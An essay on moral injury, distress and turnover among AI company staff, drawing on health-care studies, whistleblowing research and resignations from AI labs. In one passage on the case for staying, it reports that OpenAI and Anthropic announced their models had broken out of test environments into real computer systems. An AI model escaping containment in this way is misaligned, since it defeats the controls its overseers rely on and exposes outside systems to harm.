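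Owen can blame competition between companies, and this external explanation should give him some protection from shame. He can hardly call this cause temporary when he goes back to the same work every Monday, though unlike a veteran he can still stop doing it.

Someone who expects AI to kill his children will be frightened, but fear is not moral injury. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether he would feel much better if he became a schoolteacher and AI developed exactly as before. The new job might help if he is troubled by his own part in the danger, but it won't help much if he is troubled by the danger itself.

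### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His work helped make models more capable, and he was not on the safety staff. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

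He criticized each company for a different reason. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. His criticism of Anthropic is more relevant to moral injury, since people who don't see a danger have no moral conflict about it.

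Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports an interview in which Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is some evidence that he meant what he said, but four months is a short time to get to know a company.

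Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who were staying agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

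Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worried more. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers only had methods to "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But the blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that their remedies differed widely. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei had just published an essay that favoured a slower pace but ruled out halting training.

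Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but for moral injury the belief matters more than its accuracy. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have held much the same view of the danger but disagreed about whether a decent person could go on working there.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Many of their colleagues had already signed a milder statement. In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement's own page, dated July, lists 1,171, and Nolan put the figure at more than 1,300 on 9 September.

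The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. As Stan notes, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the request. The statement is therefore not evidence that a thousand people were in conflict with their employers.

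It does show that many people who build AI want someone to be able to slow it down and doubt that their own company can do so alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world was in "a deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Coxon was more cynical at Stanford in November. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. Outsiders can't check that claim about the companies' motives, but staff could well find it easier to stay when their chief executive has signed the same statement.

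### The case for staying

People who keep working on systems they believe to be dangerous can argue that someone will build the technology anyway, that a careful company is better placed to build it than a careless one, and that their replacement would care less. If all three claims are true, resigning makes the world slightly more dangerous.

There is decent evidence that someone will build such systems anyway. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon himself partly concedes the point, since he thinks agreement between countries would achieve more than protests against single companies.

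The argument that other companies would build dangerous systems anyway ignores timing. If one company's withdrawal delayed the most dangerous systems by a year, safety researchers would have another year to work. The argument is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company cites the others as its reason to continue. If staff at all of them would like to slow down, they are jointly choosing to race, and a law or treaty could change that choice. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that it is too early to give up on such measures. At the time, California had just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

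People in a race may also overestimate their rivals. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including people who had joined for the same reason.

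A careful company can do safety research on the most capable models, show its rivals that a precaution is affordable, and advise governments that are writing rules. But it can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. If nobody knows how to build a system safely, even the most careful company shouldn't build it unless a less careful one otherwise would. So this part of the case depends heavily on the claim that someone else would go ahead.

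It is also unclear whether a company can stay careful under competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Mills. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it now has more investors to satisfy. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Yet that summer both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. A careful company that keeps up with the leaders also gives them another competitor to fear, which could make everyone go faster.

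The argument for staying because a replacement would care less is strongest for safety staff. If Owen resigns and his successor runs the same tests with less attention, a dangerous model may get through. The argument is much weaker for someone who makes models more capable, because a less able or less enthusiastic replacement would slow down the work they thought dangerous. It also depends on Owen's concern affecting what he does. If he has never delayed a release and can't name anything that would make him resign, an indifferent replacement might do just as well.

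The claim about replacements also omits what people can achieve by leaving publicly. paddo reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, though few researchers could expect that many. But Hubinger's reply was striking largely because he still worked there. The case for staying seems reasonable for safety staff with some influence over releases, and weak for pretraining staff who share Coxon's beliefs.

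### George the chemist

A worker with a good argument for staying may still feel conflicted. In 1973 Bernard Williams, the philosopher who later described agent-regret, imagined a chemist called George who has a new doctorate, small children, poor health and no work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will do the work with more zeal.

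If only results count, George should obviously take the job, because his family will have an income and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thought this overlooked George's opposition to these weapons, which is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and the fact that he would have to do the work himself every day. A utilitarian can answer that George's misery counts like any other harm, and is small compared with a nerve gas attack. That may be right about what he should do, but even if George accepts the reasoning, he will spend his working life on something he hates.

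AI workers differ from George in some ways. He thinks the weapons are bad from the start, whereas the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* begin by hoping that AI will help create "a dramatically better future". George also does good mainly by working less zealously than his replacement would, while Owen can do his job as well as possible without betraying his beliefs, so the example fits a worried pretraining researcher better than a safety tester. Finally, George knows who would replace him, but real workers can usually only guess.

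### Many hands

Owen may also find it hard to identify his own part in the danger. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

Suppose the 5,000 people at Owen's company together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee if we divide them equally. But if Owen resigned and the company hired someone just like him, the risk would hardly change, so if we count only the difference his resignation would make, he is responsible for almost none of those deaths.

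The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected both methods in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that dividing up the total gives wrong answers, but that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody would notice its effect alone. That seems the best way to think about Owen's job, though it doesn't quantify his responsibility. Two people doing identical work could feel very different amounts of guilt, depending on which method they find natural.

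### Adapting without feeling injured

Many people in Owen's position will probably adapt and feel fine. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people normally avoid doing what they think is wrong because they would condemn themselves for it. But they can switch off this self-condemnation without changing their moral standards. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. People give harmful work a worthy purpose, describe it in bland language or compare it with something worse. They attribute responsibility to their superiors or spread it across a group. They play down the consequences, and dehumanise or blame the victims.

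In a 2005 study of staff in American maximum-security prisons, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found the most moral disengagement among the teams that carried out executions. Guards who took no part in executions showed less, and the staff who comforted the families showed the least. People who already found executions easy to justify may have been more willing to join the teams, so the study can't show that the work changed anyone.

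The case for staying fits Bandura's list uncomfortably well, because staff who make it cite a worthy purpose, compare their company with worse ones, and hold competitors responsible for the race. It may still be true, just as a soldier who says he is fighting to stop a massacre may be telling the truth. A better test of disengagement is whether people's beliefs respond to evidence. If Owen said last year that he would resign if the company halved its testing time, and he now has reasons why half is plenty, he is probably disengaging. Hubinger and Marks publicly described the worst consequences rather than playing them down.

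Moral disengagement could be worse for oversight than moral injury. A tester who feels guilty may still look hard for dangers, at least for a while, but one who has stopped feeling responsible might look less hard without noticing. He would also show little sign of injury on any moral injury questionnaire.

### Injury or moral agency?

It is simpler to see a resignation like Coxon's as an act of moral judgement than as a symptom of moral injury. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks do not appear to have described themselves as morally injured. In the 2009 account, shame makes people hide, whereas Coxon addressed millions of people online and about 200 at Stanford, where he proposed that no more than 5% of AI computing should go to training. According to Grayson, he even told technically minded students that they had about a year left to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which he would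 be unlikely to do if he found the work shameful. He said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind", but this sounds like frustration at his lack of influence.

Someone can act with agency and still be injured, though. Trust-violation injury involves anger and distrust, which might drive a person to speak out, and Coxon clearly distrusts the companies. But distrust can also be a correct judgement about an employer. Litz would call it an injury only if it seriously disrupted the person's life, and we can learn very little about that from public statements.

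To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question people before they leave. They could ask several hundred employees of AI companies how likely they think a catastrophe is, and give them a version of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale that asks about continuing work instead of one worst event. Eighteen months later, they could see who had resigned. If injury causes resignations, those who left should have started with more shame or loss of trust, and more difficulty in daily life, than equally worried colleagues who stayed. If the two groups started out alike, moral judgement would be the better explanation. Researchers should also question those who left again, because distress that outlasts the job is more likely to be an injury. The signatories of the July statement would be the easiest to find, but those who could sign with their employer's approval may be the least troubled.

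## Effects on judgement and staff turnover

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyal employees put off leaving and may complain more while they still expect an improvement. Psychologists including Caryl Rusbult and Dan Farrell later added a response they called neglect, in which people stay but stop trying.

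Suppose Ana's company has again refused to report a threatening user. She could resign, argue for a different rule, or wait loyally for her managers to change their minds. She could also keep her job and stop reading carefully. Her employer would find this last response hardest to notice, because a reviewer who no longer cares can still meet her quota, perhaps more easily than before.

### How distress could change a safety judgement

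Ana can miss a real danger or flag something harmless. Distress could affect both kinds of mistake.

A new threat may no longer alarm a reviewer who has read thousands of them. This desensitisation would make her miss more dangers but raise fewer false alarms. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study said that becoming hardened can cloud judgement. But it need not do so. A surgeon, for example, works better once the sight of blood no longer makes them feel faint. The risk is greatest for reviewers who use their own shock to judge how serious something is.

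Avoidance would mostly cause workers to miss problems, especially in the subjects they find hardest. Ana might skim any conversation about children, and Maya, the red-teamer, might never ask a chatbot about them. A moderator who can't bear to watch a video might instead remove it after two seconds, which would produce false alarms.

Hypervigilance has the opposite effect. After missing a threat that was later carried out, Ana might suspect everyone who writes a violent short story of planning a murder. She would miss fewer real threats, at least until she sent investigators so many reports that the ones about real threats had to wait.

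A cynical reviewer may recognise a threat but not report it, because she thinks nobody will act. The company then misses the threat, and more training in recognising threats won't help. She will probably also raise fewer false alarms, so her manager may think she has become more efficient.

Small changes in the detection rate matter because real threats are rare. In an invented example, Ana's team reviews 10,000 flagged conversations, 20 of which contain real threats. The team catches 90% of the threats and misses 2. A year later it catches 80% and misses 4, so a ten-point fall in detection has doubled the number of threats it misses.

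Ordinary quality checks would hardly show the change. If the team wrongly reported 5% of harmless conversations in both years, its overall accuracy would fall from 94.99% to 94.97%. A random sample of 200 conversations would usually contain no real threats. Hypervigilance would be easier to spot. If the team caught 95% of threats but wrongly reported 10% of harmless conversations, it would miss only 1 threat, but its false reports would rise from about 500 to about 1,000.

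### Accuracy after exposure

Nobody appears to have tested how well content reviewers detect real threats before and after months of exposure. The closest evidence comes from people who did other rating tasks.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) asked 17,280 Americans to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With age, politics and other traits held equal, people who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, while people who had been targets of it had 1.48 times the odds. If someone with neither experience flags 30 comments in 100, a witness would flag about 25 and a target about 39.

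This looks like desensitisation in witnesses and heightened sensitivity in targets. People who are quick to see toxicity should also be quick to say they have witnessed it, which would mask some of the desensitisation, so the real effect of witnessing could be larger. But the study compared different people at one time, and most of them had presumably scrolled past such comments rather than moderated them all day. It also measured where people draw the line, not whether they were right, because there is no correct answer to how toxic a comment is.

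A rater's standards can also shift within one session, without any distress. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they tended to score texts as less opinionated after reading several highly opinionated ones in a row. The paper cites similar order effects in hate speech labelling. A reviewer who has just read ten death threats may therefore underrate the severity of the next item by comparison. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hateful posts for moderators, discusses both numbing and heightened reactions after long exposure but does not directly measure either.

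The best experiments on professional moderators are about belief. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports on 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 COVID-19 headlines, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and repetition increased belief in false headlines about as much as in true ones. The effect was similar among the general public in both countries, so experience as a moderator seems to give little protection.

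In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some judged the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them. For this group, repetition no longer made the false headlines more believable. That is encouraging for people who check facts, but many moderators check posts against a policy and may never consider whether a claim is true.

A moderator who comes to believe a false claim will probably miss it next time. But the effect is small, at three percentage points after one repetition, and it doesn't depend on guilt or betrayal, since a contented moderator could show it too. A company whose reviewers were missing more than they used to couldn't assume that moral injury was the reason.

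### Errors in health care

There is much more research on doctors' mistakes, though most of it concerns burnout. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 20,643 doctors, in which those with burnout had 2.72 times the odds of reporting an error.

The link between burnout and errors often disappears when someone other than the staff member counts the errors. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* (2025) describes two reviews that tied burnout to errors staff believed they had made, but not to errors found by checking patients' charts. In a study of 7,395 American surgical residents, those with burnout were three times as likely to report harmful errors, yet their patients did no worse after surgery.

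Abd Elsadek, Kassem and colleagues (2025) cite that study in *Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians* and report a stricter test in Alexandria, Egypt. Two pharmacists independently checked 50 prescriptions from each of 118 family doctors and found 46 errors for every 100 medicines, most often a wrong dose. Doctors with burnout made errors at 1.09 times the rate of the others, but the margin of error runs from 0.94 to 1.27, so the true effect could be nothing or as much as 27% more errors. Depression made no clear difference either. The doctors wrote prescriptions by hand, and over a third of the errors were paperwork errors, such as missing patient details, so problems that affected everyone may have hidden a modest effect of burnout.

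The gap may exist because exhausted, self-critical doctors remember more of their mistakes or judge them more harshly, or because they remember real mistakes that were never recorded in the chart. Either way, an AI company that wants to know whether distress is affecting its reviewers should test them on cases with known answers, because their own reports may mostly reflect how bad they feel.

Studies of moral injury itself face the further problem that errors can cause it. *Prevalence and Predictors of Moral Injury Symptoms in Health Care Professionals* (Mantri, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 181 staff at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Those who had made a medical error in the past month had more symptoms of moral injury, even after the researchers accounted for burnout. Shao et al. (2025) treated medical errors or disputes as a possible cause of moral injury and asked 421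 Chinese physicians whether they had experienced any, but these were not among the five main predictors. Both surveys were cross-sectional.

Errors and moral injury could also reinforce each other. Ana felt ashamed because she missed a threat, and if shame now makes her avoid similar conversations, she is likely to miss another. This seems plausible, but researchers would need to track the same people's errors and symptoms over time to test it.

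### Intending to leave

Health workers with more moral distress are much more likely to say they want to leave. *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians* (Tutty, West and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 5,741 physicians, who rated their recent moral distress from 0 to 10. Among those who scored 4 or more, 34.4% intended to leave their practice within two years, compared with 18.2% of the others. In *Measuring moral distress in Swedish maternal and neonatal healthcare* (2026), 32% of highly distressed staff often or always intended to leave, compared with 14% of the rest. *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals* found a correlation of 0.52 between moral distress and intention to leave among intensive care staff.

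The American survey had very low response rates, between 7.5% and 12.2% in its main samples, though the respondents resembled American physicians in general. A bigger problem is that Tutty and colleagues did not adjust for burnout when they compared intentions. Of the highly distressed physicians, 75.1% had burnout, compared with 30.7% of the others, so some of the gap in intentions may be due to exhaustion.

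*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* (2026) did adjust for workplace, experience and education. Each extra point on a moral distress scale from 0 to 432 was associated with 1.6% higher odds of considering leaving, so a difference of 50 points would roughly double the odds. However, only 34 of the 183 dietitians were considering leaving, and they too were surveyed only once.

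There is less research on moral injury than on moral distress. *Why Are Healthcare Providers Leaving Their Jobs?* cites studies that link moral injury, moral distress and burnout each to thoughts of leaving during the pandemic. Croak and colleagues report that health workers who experience potentially morally injurious events are more likely to leave health care, but they call the quantitative evidence on work outcomes limited. Higginbottom, Stoeck and colleagues (2026), in *NHS healthcare worker experiences of moral injury*, re-interviewed 15 British health workers after three years, partly because little is known about moral injury over the long term.

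### Actually leaving

People who say they will leave a job are more likely to go than those who don't, but they often stay. In 2013, 133 physicians at Stanford said they intended to leave within two years. By 2015, 24.8% of them had left, compared with 7.8% of those who had not planned to, according to *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden*.

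If the physicians in Tutty and colleagues' study acted on their intentions to leave as often as Stanford's did, and distress affected departures only through those intentions, about 14% of the highly distressed would leave within two years, compared with 11% of the others. A gap of 16 percentage points in intentions would shrink to about 3 points in departures. This calculation is rough, but it is a good reason not to treat a survey of intentions as a forecast.

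Some researchers have asked people whether moral distress has made them leave a job. In *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* (2026), 8 of 45 cancer surgeons had considered leaving a previous post for this reason, and 3 had left one. *Moral Distress in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* cites an earlier Italian study in which 13.7% had moved to another ward or hospital. All the respondents still worked in health care, so the figures exclude anyone who left the field because of moral distress.

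*Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* tested a moral distress questionnaire on 322 health professionals, 80 of whom had left a position because of moral distress. Those 80 still averaged 126.8 on the questionnaire, compared with 119.5 for those who had considered leaving but stayed, and 66.1 for those who had done neither. Distress was therefore much higher among people who had considered leaving, but differed little between those who left and those who stayed. Money, family and the availability of other jobs may determine which of them leave. The leavers' high scores also suggest that changing jobs may not end moral distress, especially if the new job is much like the old one.

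The evidence from recorded departures is mainly about burnout. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* (2026) found consistent evidence that workers who initially had heavier demands and more emotional exhaustion were more likely to leave later. *Hospital doctor turnover and retention*, another review, summarises what appears to be the Stanford study, in which burnt-out physicians were more than twice as likely to leave. Nobody appears to have measured moral injury in a workforce and then recorded who left.

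### Departures from AI safety teams

AI companies don't generally publish how many of their safety staff leave, so the public record is mostly statements by people who chose to speak. The best-known departures were from OpenAI in 2024. In May, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The company then broke up the team.

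Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier, said he had lost trust in its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) responsibly. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate, but it suggests nearly half the group left within months.

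Others who left OpenAI gave different reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and hands-on research. He said he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who had led work on safety systems, said that after seven years she was ready for something new. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI.

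OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on it, resigned soon afterwards and said she could pursue the mission better from outside. Changes at the company and the loss of many people who had shaped its culture had also unsettled her. Steven Adler, who left in November 2024 after four years of safety work there, later wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

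Similar departures occurred outside OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Jacob Coxon's resignation that September attracted more attention, but he was not on the safety staff.

These statements express a good deal of lost trust and fear, and some moral conflict, but none of them is evidence that its author was morally injured. They are also a biased sample. People with a grievance have more reason to post about leaving than people who leave for practical reasons such as a shorter commute, though some people with grievances keep quiet for legal or financial reasons.

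SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is consistent with safety staff leaving companies they distrust. But the figures cover all kinds of employees, and a fast-growing company whose shares are rising fast can keep people for other reasons.

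Competitors' pay offers were also large. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few safety researchers will ever get such an offer, but an experienced one can usually find another job, and it may pay more. Reorganisation also affects turnover. Campbell mentioned the end of her team, and in February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and described the change as routine. Someone whose team is disbanded may leave because the company no longer seems to care about the work, or because their new role there is dull.

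These causes can overlap. Within weeks, Leike moved to a similar job at Anthropic, a company he presumably trusted more, and the move could have been both a protest and a response to a better offer. On this evidence, moral conflict clearly contributed to several prominent departures, but the share of all departures it accounts for is unknown.

### What turnover costs oversight

When Owen, the safety tester, leaves his company, his successor gets his written reports. But she may not learn that last year's model passed one test only because of a scoring fault, or which manager will answer a call on a Sunday. Some of this knowledge takes years to rebuild, and a company that releases a new model every few months will release several in that time.

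Turnover isn't always a loss, since some people who leave are tired or bad at the job, but there is no reason to assume that the weakest people go. *Hospital doctor turnover and retention* summarises a British study of senior doctors who stopped practising after regular checks on their fitness to work were introduced. Their care had been no worse, judged by death rates, than that of the doctors who stayed.

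Hirschman was more worried about losing critics. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they were losing customers to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. A safety team could lose its critics in the same way. If the most worried researchers leave each time the company takes a risk, the next risk will meet less opposition, and managers may take the silence for agreement. Campbell's statement suggests that one departure can also encourage another.

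Turnover makes safety staff more at ease with risk only if worried people leave faster than relaxed ones and their replacements are less worried than they were. There is little evidence that either happens. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, stayed at Anthropic despite their public warnings, and people who leave for money may be the least worried. A company could check by asking its safety staff in an anonymous yearly survey how much risk they would accept. It could then compare the earlier answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed and those who replaced them.

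A critic who leaves a company can still be useful. Leike and Schulman took their knowledge from OpenAI to Anthropic, which may have made Anthropic's models safer and left OpenAI with fewer people to object. Others went outside the industry. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. A public resignation combines exit with voice, and it can reach legislators who would never have seen an internal memo.

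But someone who has left the company can't read the test results for an unreleased model or object at the meeting where executives decide to launch it. Their knowledge of the company also goes out of date within a year or two. Outside scrutiny therefore makes up for only part of the loss, and mainly when the person who left is senior enough for people to listen. A content reviewer who quits an outsourcing company in Nairobi or Manila is unlikely to get that attention.

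## Silence and whistleblowing

A worker who sees a danger and stays in the job may still tell nobody. In 2003 the management scholar Linn Van Dyne and her colleagues distinguished defensive silence, in which people fear what will happen if they speak, from acquiescent silence, in which they have given up hope of changing anything. That year Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom remembered an important concern they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. About a quarter said speaking up would be futile, about as many feared punishment, and slightly more worried about being seen as complainers.

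Employees who stay silent out of fear need a different remedy from those who think objecting is futile. Suppose Ana wants to object because her company has again refused to report a threatening user. A law against retaliation might help her if she is afraid of losing her job, but even complete protection gives her no reason to object if she thinks she can't change the company's rule on reporting.

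### How moral injury could silence people or make them speak

Moral injury could strengthen both reasons for silence, fear of punishment and a sense of futility. Someone whose managers have betrayed her may expect them to do it again, and so overestimate the risk of punishment. Shame can add to the fear. Ana, who once marked a real threat as fiction, may worry that if she criticises the company's rule on threats, someone will look up her old decisions. She may also feel that she has no right to criticise anybody. Loss of trust makes reporting seem futile more directly, because a person who believes that nobody in charge cares about right and wrong will think she has nobody to tell. But an employee without a moral injury may also stay silent after watching her company ignore three reports and push out a critic, and she may be judging her chances correctly.

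The same feelings could also make Ana speak up. Someone who feels guilty may report the danger to make amends, and anger can make a person willing to challenge someone powerful. Anger may also change whom she tells, since she could lose all trust in her managers and still trust a regulator or a journalist. Managers might then notice that complaints had stopped and only later learn that someone had reported the concern outside the organization.

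The Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, proposes that people disclose wrongdoing partly to avoid moral injury. It notes that whistleblowers often say they couldn't have lived with themselves if they had stayed silent. That may be true of many of them, but this evidence leaves out people who stayed silent and weren't troubled by it.

No study appears to have measured moral injury and then recorded whether people spoke up. The closest evidence concerns general mental health. *What determines the 'culture of silence'?* studied sexual harassment among 469 staff and doctoral students at a Swedish university. Of those with good mental health, 17.6% had reported harassment, compared with 17.1% of those with poor mental health. Distress might therefore make no difference, or it might silence some people and prompt roughly as many others to speak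 up. The study also concerned harassment rather than a danger to strangers, and it measured mental health only once.

### What stops software engineers

There is better evidence on why technology workers don't act on their moral concerns. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced programmers, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and asked participants whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. The survey can't show how common such concerns are, because people who had them were more likely to volunteer. Few of the reported concerns involve the kind of company that trains leading AI models.

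Many of the obstacles were practical. Respondents had families to support, and one interviewee explained that Indians on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. Some had reason to fear punishment. One programmer saw that rounding errors in a program could wrongly deny people insurance, and he proposed a fix. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him unless he did the work as instructed, so he quit. A director told another interviewee, who worked in the aid sector, that it was small and his career there was pretty much over.

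A friendly workplace didn't always make it easier to object. Some respondents found it harder because their boss was nice to them, and one said working remotely made it easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Whether raising a concern was futile depended heavily on what it was about. When an engineer found a fault in software used to simulate lifting cranes, his company investigated at once, because fixing it served everyone's interests. An interviewee at a payday lender objected to the business itself. Raising that would have meant asking the founders to close the company, and he concluded, "It's not really a concern you can raise." AI workers probably face the same difference. A red-teamer who finds a gap in a filter is telling her managers something they want to know. Managers would be much less receptive if Owen, the safety tester, argued that the company should not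 train its next model.

Some people succeeded by hiding their reasons. A researcher who worried that a facial identification project would lead to surveillance told his managers that the team was too small for it, and they switched to an easier and less intrusive task. His managers may never have learned that anyone had a moral objection, so they could propose the same project again when they had more staff.

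Raising a concern could itself be distressing. One interviewee spent weeks in bed with serious depression after a failed attempt to raise one. The programmer from the insurance project said the experience had made him cynical, and that he tried not to get too involved in new jobs so he could leave easily. His reaction resembles the loss of trust in moral injury, but Widder and colleagues did not measure moral injury.

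In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) asked 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used for surveillance. Of these, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The 74% figure doesn't show that most developers would knowingly do wrong, because some may have thought that a security feature with a possible misuse was acceptable, and the sample was not random. The share who refuse is probably lower in real life, where people can lose their jobs for refusing.

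### Reporting channels at AI companies

Surveys of AI company staff on this subject are only beginning. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better whistleblower protection, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they can use, but AIWI has not yet published results.

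So far, the evidence comes mainly from interviews by campaigners. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders don't know, understand or trust the internal channels. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." These remarks show that defensive silence exists at these companies, but not how common it is.

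Internal channels matter because most people try them first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first raised the problem inside their organisations. AIWI found the same in all six cases of named technology whistleblowers it examined, and reports that each company eventually changed something. This gives some reason to think that speaking up isn't futile, but six well-known cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones, because warnings that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known.

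AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven leading AI companies have made public, and finds wide differences in which concerns people can report, how far the company promises to protect them, and how independent the reviewers are. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that some companies have published their policies, while one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. A published policy might reduce fear, since employees could read it without asking anyone. It would do less to reduce the sense that reporting is futile unless the company also published how many reports it received and what it did about them.

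### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the demand and told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements they had signed.

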